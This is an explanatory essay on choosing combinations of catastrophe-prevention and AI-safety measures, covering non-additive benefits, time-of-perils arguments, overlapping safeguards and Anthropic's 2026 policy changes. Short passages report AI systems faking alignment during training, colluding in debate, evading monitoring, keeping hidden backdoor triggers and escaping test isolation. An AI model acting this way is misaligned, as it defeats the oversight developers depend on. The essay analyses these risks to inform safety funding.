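The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show the problem with a small example. People consume one unit today and expect to consume one unit at a later date. Two catastrophes will certainly strike before then unless people avert them, and each halves consumption. Risk aversion is 2, which gives a simple formula:

**welfare = −(1 ÷ consumption today) − (1 ÷ consumption later)**

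If both catastrophes strike, later consumption falls to a quarter and welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. Averting one of them raises later consumption to a half and welfare to −3, before subtracting what people give up to avert it. They give up the same share of consumption at both dates. Giving up 40% would take welfare from −3 back to −5, so 40% is the most they would give up to avert one catastrophe. By the same calculation, they would give up at most 60% to avert both, which is less than the 80% obtained by adding the amounts for each catastrophe alone.

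They would pay at most 33% to avert the catastrophe if it were the only one they faced. They will pay 40% when there are two, because the other is a background risk that makes them expect to be poorer, and a further loss hurts more when people are poor.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each one passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, because people would pay 40%.

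| Catastrophes averted | Welfare before paying | Share of consumption left after paying | Welfare after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 100% | −5 |
| One | −3 | 65% | −4.62 |
| Both | −2 | 42% | −4.73 |

The best choice is to avert exactly one catastrophe. Averting it removes the background risk that made averting the other more valuable, so people would then pay only 33% to avert the other, less than the 35% it costs. An official who tested each project separately would approve both and leave everyone worse off than if only one had been approved.

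### Benefits add and costs multiply

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, catastrophes of several types strike at random and can recur. Each one permanently reduces consumption by a random fraction, and averting a type costs a fixed share of consumption forever. To compare the types, they convert the percentages into utility:

**B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1**

**K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1**

Here w is the largest share of consumption people would give up to avert the catastrophe, τ is the share that averting it costs, and η is risk aversion, which is above 1. If η is 2 and a measure costs 20% of consumption, K is (1 ÷ 0.8) − 1, or 0.25.

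The benefits B of several measures add up, because each type of catastrophe changes one term in the welfare formula by its own fixed amount. The costs multiply, because each measure takes a share of whatever the others have left. Society should therefore choose the set of catastrophes with the highest score:

**score = (1 + sum of the B's) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)'s)**

If society is already going to avert catastrophe 1, it should also avert catastrophe 2 only if:

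**B₂ ÷ K₂ > 1 + B₁**

If catastrophe 2 were the only threat, B₂ ÷ K₂ would only have to exceed 1. Suppose risk aversion is 3, people would pay 60% of consumption to avert catastrophe 1 and 20% to avert catastrophe 2, and averting catastrophe 2 costs 10%. B₂ ÷ K₂ is then about 2.4, but it would have to exceed 6.25. Society should therefore not avert catastrophe 2, even though people would pay twice what averting it costs.

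The cost of averting catastrophe 1 does not appear in the hurdle. Even a free measure against it would raise the standard for catastrophe 2, because it makes the future less bleak. (The two-period example follows a slightly different rule, because both catastrophes are certain to strike and their effects compound.)

There is also no simple order for choosing which catastrophes to avert. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, risk aversion is 2 and there are three catastrophes, X, Y and Z. People would pay half their consumption to avert X, and averting it costs a third. They would pay 37.5% to avert Y and the same to avert Z, and averting each costs a fifth.

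| Averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Y alone | 1.28 |
| X alone | 1.33 |
| X and Y | 1.39 |
| X, Y and Z | 1.37 |
| Y and Z | 1.41 |

Someone who starts with the best single project and keeps adding the next best will avert X, then Y, and then stop. They will miss the best choice, which is to avert Y and Z and accept X.

Ranking the projects by B ÷ K would give the right answer here, but it can fail in other cases. In a more extreme example, one catastrophe has a ratio of 20 and another has a ratio of 9. If society can only avert each catastrophe completely or not at all, it does best to avert only the one with the lower ratio, because that catastrophe is so much larger. The reliable method is to check every combination of projects, and seven catastrophes give 128 combinations.

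The ordinary test does work if risk aversion is exactly 1 or if the projects are small enough in total. In the working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2014) note that if the costs and benefits of averting X, Y and Z were all small enough, society should avert all three. But many small projects can add up to a large one. If people face many minor catastrophes, each worth 2% of consumption to avert at a cost of 1.5%, they should avert only 17 with a risk aversion of 2 and only six with a risk aversion of 4.

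Most AI measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe without eliminating it. The model covers this case, because halving the risk provides half of B. However, people's willingness to pay to halve a risk is more than half their willingness to pay to eliminate it. With a risk aversion of 2, people who would give up 50% of consumption to eliminate a risk would give up 33% to halve it.

### Seven real dangers

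Martin and Pindyck apply their rule to seven dangers, using rough figures for how often each occurs, how much damage it does and how much it would cost to avert. Considered on its own, each danger is worth averting at both levels of risk aversion, but society should not avert all seven at either level.

| Catastrophe | Cost, as a share of consumption | Worth at risk aversion 2 | Avert? | Worth at risk aversion 4 | Avert? |
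|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 2% | 15.9% | yes | 30.9% | yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | no | 18.0% | yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | yes | 14.1% | yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | yes | 7.9% | no |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | yes | 9.6% | yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | yes | 8.2% | no |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | no | 2.0% | no |

With a risk aversion of 4, the amounts people would pay to avert each of the seven catastrophes alone add up to about 91% of consumption, but they would pay only 44% to avert all seven together.

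Climate catastrophe overtakes bioterrorism in the ranking as risk aversion rises. Martin and Pindyck assume that a climate catastrophe has a 0.4% chance of happening each year and would cut consumption by about 20%. They assume a bioterrorist attack is ten times as likely but would cut consumption by only 3%. At a risk aversion of 2, averting either is worth about the same. At 4, averting the climate catastrophe is worth more than twice as much, because greater risk aversion gives more weight to the worst outcomes. Averting a severe but unlikely AI catastrophe that people could survive would probably also become relatively more valuable as risk aversion rises.

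The figures are weak evidence for any particular list of catastrophes to avert. Martin and Pindyck stress that they are rough, and some are little more than guesses. One expert had put the chance of nuclear terrorism in the United States at about 50% over ten years, while others put it at around 5%, so Martin and Pindyck used a figure in between. They found no estimate of the cost of preventing a severe pandemic. Small changes in the figures can also alter the list. With a risk aversion of 2, society should also avert the climate catastrophe if doing so costs 3.3% of consumption instead of 4%.

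The seven do not include AI, but the rule shows how high the hurdle would be for an AI measure. If society averted the five catastrophes chosen at a risk aversion of 2, any further measure would need a benefit of at least 1.45 times its cost. With the four chosen at a risk aversion of 4, the hurdle would be about 4.8. An AI measure that returned $20 for every dollar would clear both hurdles, while one that returned $2 would clear only the lower one. Governments are not close to eliminating these dangers, so the hurdle today is probably much nearer to 1. For a $1 billion grant, uncertainty about whether it works matters far more than this hurdle.

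### Catastrophes that kill

Martin and Pindyck's 2015 model represents every catastrophe as a loss of consumption. A pandemic that kills 3.5% of the population, for example, counts as a 17.5% fall in everyone's consumption. This is a reasonable shortcut for a disaster that most people survive, but extinction leaves no survivors, and it can't happen twice.

In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) model deaths more carefully. They consider both pandemics, which kill people, and economic crises, which make people poorer. They use the value of a statistical life to calculate what loss of consumption would be as bad as dying. If that value is seven times lifetime consumption and risk aversion is 2, a death is as bad as losing 87.5% of consumption.

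Background risk still matters a great deal in this version. Under the more cautious assumptions, people would give up about 10% of consumption to avert pandemics, and about two-fifths of that is due to the threat of economic crises. But the rule that benefits add and costs multiply no longer holds, because a deadly catastrophe divides the population into the living and the dead. To find the best policy, a government has to calculate welfare directly for each combination of measures.

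This version doesn't apply to extinction either, because the value of a statistical life is only suitable for small risks of death. Martin and Pindyck warn that adding up these values overstates what society would pay when many lives are at stake. By their figures, the total for all Americans would be $3,000 trillion, about four times the present value of US output over the next 40 years. Their results are therefore a better guide to an AI-enabled cyberattack that wrecks the economy, or a pandemic that kills a few percent of the population, than to human extinction.

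### Surviving one danger only to die from another

Suppose AI and nuclear war each have an independent 50% chance of ending humanity this century. The chance of surviving both is 25%. Removing the risk from AI raises it to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points. Removing the risk from nuclear war as well raises it to 100%, a gain of another 50 points. The general formula is:

**gain from removing a risk = size of the risk × chance of surviving all the others**

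The effect almost vanishes when the risks are small.

| Size of each of two risks | Chance of surviving both | Gain from removing one | Further gain from removing the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25 points | 50 points |
| 20% | 64% | 16 points | 20 points |
| 10% | 81% | 9 points | 10 points |
| 1% | 98.01% | 0.99 points | 1 point |

When risks are large, an official who judges each project separately can reject projects that are worth funding together, which is the opposite of the mistake in the two-period example. Suppose society faces two independent 50% risks of catastrophe, and removing each one costs as much as a 30-point increase in the chance of survival is worth. Removing only one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, a gain of 25 points, which doesn't justify the cost. Removing both raises it to 100%, a gain of 75 points at a cost equivalent to 60, so society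 should fund both projects.

For decisions about the next decade, the correction for other dangers is usually too small to matter. If all dangers other than AI carry a total extinction risk of 2%, a funder who ignores them overstates the value of removing the risk from AI by about 2%. Experts disagree far more than that about the risk from AI.

Other dangers can also affect how much people would pay to remove a small risk from AI. A 50% risk of nuclear war roughly halves that amount if they pay now, while they are certainly alive. If they pay with money they could spend only if they survived, the risk of war also halves the expected value of that money, so the two effects cancel out. Economists call a version of this the "dead anyway" effect, because people who expect to die have less reason to hold on to their money.

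Health economists have studied competing risks of this kind in individuals. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) argues that judging a health programme only by the disease it targets can significantly understate its benefits. An earlier version, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997), explains that people have little reason to protect themselves against one disease if another is likely to kill them first. A vaccine that removes the more immediate danger therefore gives them a reason to take better care of their health in other ways. The 1997 paper reports evidence from a United Nations immunisation programme of such spillovers between causes of death linked by behaviour rather than biology.

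Preventing nuclear war might likewise make governments more willing to invest in AI safety. But the evidence comes from people protecting their own health, and governments may respond very differently. They could, for example, become complacent after a success. The effect isn't guaranteed even for individuals. Chang, an economist who developed a theory of these health decisions, found that investments against different causes of death can become substitutes if certain conditions fail.

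### The dangers of later centuries

The value of preventing a catastrophe today also depends on the dangers humanity will face in later centuries. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) uses this fact to challenge the common argument that preventing extinction has astronomical value because humanity could survive for millions of years, and is especially urgent because the risk is high. Toby Ord, for example, put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad replies that if the risk stays that high in later centuries, humanity is unlikely to have a long future to protect.

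His simplest model builds on work by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, as Thorstad (2022) acknowledges in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. Every century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is:

**v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r) ÷ r**

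The future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later centuries. Its value takes three steps to calculate:

1. Surviving this century is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for everything after it, which comes to v ÷ r.
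2. The measure raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r.
3. Multiplying the two gives f × r × v ÷ r, which equals f × v.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century's value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century's value, because the same risk returns in the next century.

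Reducing extinction risk by one basis point is worth less when the risk is higher in every century. If the risk is 0.2% per century, removing one basis point from this century's risk adds about five years to humanity's expected future. If the risk is 20% per century, the same reduction adds about 18 days. A funder who believes the risk is high in every century should therefore value each basis point less than an optimist does.

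This objection is strong against claims of astronomical value, but much weaker against AI safety measures in general. Measure C, the invented $500 million security project, removes 10 basis points of risk. If the risk from all sources is 20% in every century, that reduction is worth half a year of human existence. For 8 billion people, that is 4 billion years of life, at about 12 cents each. A charity that saves a life for $5,000 pays about $100 per year of life if the person would otherwise lose 50 years. Measure C would therefore still be far more cost-effective than the charity if it worked as well as the example assumes. Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk may be valuable, though perhaps not astronomically so.

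He also tests more generous assumptions, such as later centuries being worth more because more people will be alive or their lives will be better. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, the measure is worth f × v ÷ r. At a risk of 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half of the present century's value. At 0.2%, it is worth 50 times that value, so under this assumption pessimism about the risk lowers the value of the work a hundredfold.

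Some measures, such as a lasting international institution, might also reduce the risk in every future century. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in all centuries is worth about 56% of the value of one century, compared with 10% if the cut lasts only for this century. This is a good reason to prefer lasting measures, but their value is still not astronomical.

### The time of perils

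The most important reply is that the risk will not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a dangerous period between gaining the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. If humanity gets through this "time of perils", it might survive for a very long time, so helping it through would be extremely valuable.

Thorstad adds this possibility to his model. The risk is r for N centuries, then falls permanently to a lower level. Most of the value of a measure that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f then comes from:

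**f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × value of the safe future**

The measure raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r, but humanity must also survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries. The table gives the value, in centuries of human existence, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
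|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing the risk now is very valuable only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense for them to do a lot to stay alive. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they should enjoy the time they have.

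Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. Pessimists, who think the risk is high, usually attribute it to powerful new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Even if nations united and counted deaths abroad as much as deaths at home, preventing extinction would become at most 20 times as important to a country with 5% of the world's population, and Thorstad thinks pessimists need a far larger change.

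Thorstad considers the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for a time of perils one of the best. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. They should therefore spend a growing share of their income on safety, which under certain conditions eventually drives the risk towards zero. Pollution can follow a similar path, rising as a country industrialises and falling once it is rich enough to clean up.

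Thorstad objects that consumption causes the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord thinks researching one would be a bad idea. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country would prefer to let others pay, and elected politicians have little reason to plan centuries ahead. These objections weaken the argument considerably, but they don't show that the risk will stay high.

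AI could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage the other risks. Thorstad sets this possibility aside because it raises too many questions for one paper, which leaves a significant gap for anyone choosing AI measures. If AI is the main danger today and could help prevent later ones, the time of perils might be short. But the highest values in the table would require AI systems and the people in charge of them to keep the risk of extinction at around one in 10,000 per century for thousands of centuries.

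Rendall (2024) accepts in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that dealing with one risk after another will not be enough, and thinks humanity needs "a real game-changer". Settling other planets would help against an asteroid or a pandemic that could not reach them all. It would probably help less against hostile AI systems, which could travel between settlements as easily as people could.

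The time of perils can dominate the calculation even if a funder thinks it is unlikely. Suppose they give a 5% chance to the most favourable case in the table, which has two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, and a 95% chance to a constant risk of 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about eight centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if they ruled out the favourable case. They could reject the high value only if they thought a time of perils extremely unlikely, but accepting it would mean relying on a guess about risks thousands of years from now, for which there is almost no evidence.

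A funder choosing between two measures against extinction in this century does not need to estimate the value of surviving the century. That value multiplies the benefit of both measures equally, so the one with the lower cost per basis point of risk reduction is the better choice. The value of the future matters when the funder compares these measures with malaria treatment, or with an institution that would reduce the risk for several centuries.

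## How measures overlap, reinforce or undo each other

If two safeguards stop the same attacks, funding both reduces risk little more than funding one. Other measures achieve almost nothing unless someone also funds a second one. A measure can also change how developers behave, which may add to its effect or cancel it. A funder who estimates each measure's effect separately and adds up the results will miss these interactions.

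### Substitutes and complements

Two measures are substitutes if having one makes the other remove less risk. They are complements if having one makes the other remove more. To find out which they are, a funder can calculate:

**interaction = risk removed together − (risk removed by the first alone + risk removed by the second alone)**

Substitutes give a negative number and complements a positive one. (This is a different problem from the one with willingness to pay, which fails to add up across catastrophes even when the measures themselves do not interact.)

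In the invented example with three measures, misuse and loss of control each carry a risk of 100 basis points. Measure A, tighter control over biological design tools, removes 20 basis points of misuse risk. Measure B, research on overseeing AI agents, removes 30 basis points of loss-of-control risk. Measure C, better security at AI companies, costs $500 million and cuts both risks by 5%. It removes 10 basis points on its own, but only 7.5 once A and B have reduced the total risk to 150.

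| Already in place | Cost per basis point of A | Of B | Of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 million | $33 million | $50 million |
| B | $50 million | – | $59 million |
| A and B | – | – | $67 million |

A and C are equally good choices at the start, but once B is in place, A is better. A funder willing to pay up to $60 million per basis point would approve all three measures if it considered them separately, but it should buy only A and B.

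The overlap here is mild because the example assumes that C stops the same share of the remaining risk. If C mainly stopped people whom A's controls would stop anyway, it could add much less. C could also add more if its better security made A more effective, since A's checks on customers don't stop someone who steals the model. If C raised A's cut in the misuse risk from 20% to 25%, it would remove 12.25 basis points after A and B, at about $41 million per basis point. To know whether C is worth buying, the funder has to know how attackers would get the tools.

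Some measures depend on each other almost completely. A test for dangerous capabilities helps only if someone can act on a bad result. Suppose a testing programme costs $100 million and removes one basis point of risk by itself, because a few developers would hold back a model that failed. Suppose a law that lets a regulator block releases has the same cost and effect by itself, because the regulator would rarely know which models to block. If the two together remove 40 basis points, they cost $5 million per basis point, but a funder judging them separately would reject both because each costs $100 million per basis point alone.

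### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from growing into a global one, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover if it does. A danger has to get through every layer to cause extinction:

**P(extinction) = c × g × e**

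Here c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. If c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 2%, the risk of extinction is 0.1%, or 10 basis points.

Halving any of the three numbers halves the risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which of them a given sum could halve the most times. Comparing percentage points would be misleading, because in this example taking one point off g lowers the risk by a fifth of a basis point, while taking one point off e lowers it by five. A number close to 100% may be very hard to halve. For example, a large asteroid strike would almost certainly be a global catastrophe from the start, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies than on trying to keep a strike from becoming a global catastrophe.

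The best layer of defence to strengthen depends on how a danger spreads. An engineered pandemic grows step by step, which gives health authorities time to respond, and it may never reach isolated communities. A hostile AI system might gain power very suddenly. It could also look for survivors and plan around their defences, so a shelter that works against a virus could fail against it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that a danger can also disable the planned response, so they advise against keeping the instructions for a power cut on a computer. Instructions for shutting down networks to stop an AI system likewise need to be available without a computer.

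The halving rule counts only extinction. Halving c also halves the number of catastrophes that fall short of extinction, while halving e doesn't help the people who die in them. If the two cost the same, a funder who cares about smaller catastrophes should choose prevention.

Measured in basis points, the layers are substitutes, though people often defend them as though each made the others more valuable. Halving c in the example removes 5 basis points, and halving e afterwards removes only 2.5. If prevention were perfect, resilience would be worth nothing. The reason to pay for all three is that returns diminish within each layer. Suppose the first halving in any layer costs $1 billion, the second $2 billion and the third $4 billion. A funder with $3 billion can halve one number twice, leaving 2.5 basis points, or halve all three once, leaving 1.25. But if the first halving of g and of e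 cost $5 billion each, all $3 billion should go to prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this, and say that defence in depth tends to be best only for those who can spend relatively large sums.

### Common-cause failure

Each probability in the formula is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. Multiplying the ordinary failure rates of safeguards can therefore give a figure that is far too low.

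Suppose an AI company has three safeguards, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Now suppose each safeguard's overall failure rate is still 10%, but there is a 2% chance that a single event defeats all three, such as theft of the model or sabotage by an employee with full access. Testing the safeguards one by one would not reveal the difference, but all three would now fail together about 2% of the time, roughly 20 times as often.

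Adding safeguards of the same kind barely helps. A fourth that also fails 10% of the time, and can be defeated by the same event, lowers the joint failure rate from 2.05% to 2.00%. A safeguard that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to about 1%. Halving the chance of the shared event would do about as much. This is the best argument for a measure like C, because someone who steals the model can ignore every restriction the company placed on its customers.

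The shared cause can be far removed from the safeguard it weakens. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert to this one, and the crowding kept taxiing planes off the separate route that normally prevented such collisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count bad global governance among the conditions that could weaken all three layers at once.

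### Do AI safeguards fail together?

The evidence on how measures interact is limited. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, knew of no earlier work devoted to the question. They checked seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely against seven conditions under which a technique might fail.

The three cheapest techniques share almost all their weaknesses. In one, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind of answers those people prefer. In another, an AI system gives the ratings, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if a model pretends to share its developers' goals during training, or if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. They also depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Human ratings could fail once systems become so capable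 that people can't judge their answers, while the other two techniques are vulnerable to a sudden jump in ability from one model to the next. A company that uses all three therefore has much less protection than it would get from three techniques with different weaknesses.

Dung and Mai found a better pair in debate and representation engineering, because each covers much of what the other misses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, which might expose a model that is deceiving its developers, but the method fails if the two systems collude. Representation engineering alters the patterns inside a model that are linked to traits such as dishonesty. It does not depend on systems refusing to collude, though a model that became deceptive early in training might evade it. Both could still fail if training generalises badly, and nobody has yet shown that debate works in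 a leading model.

The techniques with the fewest weaknesses also had the highest "safety tax", the money or performance a developer gives up to use them. One of these is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. Dung and Mai doubt that competing companies would accept its safety tax, but think a publicly funded project might.

They advise favouring techniques that fail for different reasons, even over more reliable ones that fail for the same reasons. The arithmetic above supports this, but they call their analysis highly exploratory, and it contains no measurements. Two techniques can be listed as sharing a weakness and still rarely fail in the same incident, if that weakness seldom matters.

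There is a little evidence about how measures fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which several standard training methods, used together, failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, the isolation around OpenAI's test failed and the researchers running it did not notice. Containment and monitoring can therefore fail in the same incident, but this case is little evidence of how often they do. If monitoring had worked, staff might have stopped the agents early, and the public might never have heard about it.

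### Safer systems that people use more

A driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this offsetting behaviour, and AI developers could respond to safeguards in the same way. Suppose a company makes 10 large deployments, each with a risk of 2 basis points, and a new safeguard halves that risk. The total should fall from 20 basis points to 10. If the company feels safe enough to make 15 deployments, it falls only to 15, and at 20 deployments the whole gain is gone. In general, if a safeguard removes a share s of the risk of each deployment, the total falls only if:

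**growth in deployments < s ÷ (1 − s)**

If a safeguard cuts the risk per use by 20%, a 25% increase in use cancels out the reduction. The extra use may still be worth having, since people get more benefit from AI at the same total risk, but a funder who paid to lower the chance of catastrophe has not achieved that.

Companies also respond to each other. Amodei defends a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure spreads them. thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. thezvi replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which pushes others to race as well.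 Both effects are plausible, but their sizes are unknown, and the evidence that good practices spread this way is Amodei's own account.

Behaviour can also strengthen a measure. Gruetzemacher argued for stockpiling food and spare power partly on the grounds that officials will order a shutdown sooner if they know people can live through it.

### Restraint by one company

A developer that holds back a dangerous model may achieve little if others release similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when many groups have access to a dangerous technology, the least cautious group may decide what happens. One laboratory's restraint is therefore more valuable when the others are also likely to show restraint. Suppose 20 laboratories could each publish a dangerous model, and one of them goes from a 95% to a 100% chance of withholding it. If each of the others has a 99% chance of withholding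 theirs, the chance that nobody publishes rises by about 4 percentage points. If each of the others has only an 80% chance, it rises by less than a tenth of a point.

Pausing can increase the risk. Suppose five developers create a total risk of 100 basis points, 10 from a careful one and 22.5 from each of its four rivals.

| What happens when the careful developer pauses | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Rivals carry on as before | 90 basis points |
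| Rivals take its customers and grow, to 26 basis points each | 104 basis points |
| One rival pauses too, and the others carry on as before | 67.5 basis points |

If only the last two outcomes are possible, pausing lowers the expected risk as long as the chance that a rival joins the pause is above about 11%. The decision depends much more on how rivals react than on how dangerous the careful developer's own model is.

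A pause in AI development may depend on other measures to be effective. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* predicts that a global, enforced pause would reduce risk significantly if it included a halt to the production of some computing hardware. It describes the effects of pausing large training runs only in the West, while hardware production continues, as more ambiguous. One reason could be that developers would have more computing power when the pause ended and could then advance faster.

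### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic acted on this reasoning in February 2026. Since 2023, its safety policy had said that the company would delay a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that general promise and separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing protections, but many of the stronger ones are now recommendations.

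The main reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds in its announcement that its thresholds were ambiguous in practice. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped, and it thought the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, RAND considered security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

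Williams and Freund report another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. Reaching a threshold would have required costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that it had reached one. Two parts of the policy therefore worked against each other, because the required response made Anthropic less likely to test honestly for the threshold.

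Critics saw a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Others dispute how firm the promise was. Williams and Freund note that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have gotten the impression of a binding commitment. A commenter on that post replied that a promise to delay "if needed" would be an odd way of saying that Anthropic would delay only if others did.

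Williams and Freund raise more practical objections. They argue that a pause would have credibly signalled serious danger and might have moved governments to act, and that a published report admitting a high risk while defending the release will not have the same effect. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding anything in return. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. They still came to view the change more favourably, because they value Anthropic's new risk reports and published safety goals, and prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They had already thought an actual pause unlikely. That doubt carries less weight when the loss is a catastrophe, since even a promise with a one in ten chance of being kept removes some risk.

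Anthropic has retained some conditional promises. It will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their models are safe and its own protections fall short of theirs. Conditional promises suit measures that are complements, because they commit a company to restraint when restraint is worth most. But if every company waits for strong evidence about all the others, none has to move first. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether the conditions apply.

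In November 2026 the company held back anyway, postponing the training of its next model and pausing the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei called the delays costly and asked for a law requiring outside testing, which partly answers the complaint about regulation. Yet the company's shares rose on the news, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, and six weeks is a short time, but the episode is some evidence that a leading company can slow down alone without investors immediately punishing it. The pause cannot replace the old promise, because rivals and governments can't plan around a delay that the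 company may end whenever it likes.

### Choosing a combination

A funder can allow for overlap by choosing the measure with the lowest cost per basis point, recalculating that cost for the remaining measures, and choosing again. The funder stops when the next measure would cost more per basis point than a basis point is worth. In the three-measure example, with a limit of $60 million per basis point, the funder chooses B, then A, and then stops. This method works well when measures are mild substitutes.

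This method can fail badly when measures complement each other. Suppose a funder has $200 million and can fund the testing programme, the law, or a third measure that removes 3 basis points for $100 million. The third measure looks best at $33 million per basis point, so the funder buys it and can no longer afford both the testing programme and the law, which together would have removed 40 basis points.

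All-or-nothing purchases cause a similar problem, according to an essay from the Lifeboat Foundation. Its example is a town, which either filters its water in a certain way or does not. Suppose a funder has $1 billion. One measure costs $600 million and removes 24 basis points, and two others cost $500 million each and remove 17 each. The first is the cheapest per basis point, but the remaining $400 million is not enough to buy either of the others. Those two together remove 34 basis points, if their effects add up.

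The remedy in both cases, as with Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes, is to compare whole combinations. Twenty measures give just over a million of them, which a computer can check quickly. Estimating how the measures interact is much harder, because there are 190 pairs as well as groups of three or more. A practical shortcut is to group measures that depend on each other, such as the test and the law, and treat each group as a single measure with a single price. It also helps to avoid paying for several safeguards that the same event could defeat.

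### When to spread the money

Investors diversify to avoid losing everything on one share, but a funder who wants the lowest possible chance of catastrophe does not have this reason to spread money across measures. A measure with a 50% chance of removing 20 basis points of risk and a 50% chance of removing none lowers the overall probability of catastrophe by 10 basis points, as much as a measure certain to remove 10.

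Diminishing returns are a better reason to split the money. Suppose the first half of B's budget removes 20 basis points of risk and the second half 10, while the first half of A's removes 15 and the second half 5. A funder with $500 million should spend it all on B. With $1 billion, funding half of each removes 35 basis points, compared with 30 for funding B in full.

The same reasoning applies to preparing for different futures. Suppose there is a 70% chance that attackers will need commercial AI systems and a 30% chance that they can use free ones. In either future, the first $100 million spent on measures suited to it would remove 10 basis points of risk, and the next $100 million would remove only 3. Spending $200 million on the likelier future alone would remove 9.1 basis points on average, while splitting it equally between the two would remove 10. Spending it all on the likelier future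 would be better only if that future's probability were above about 77%.

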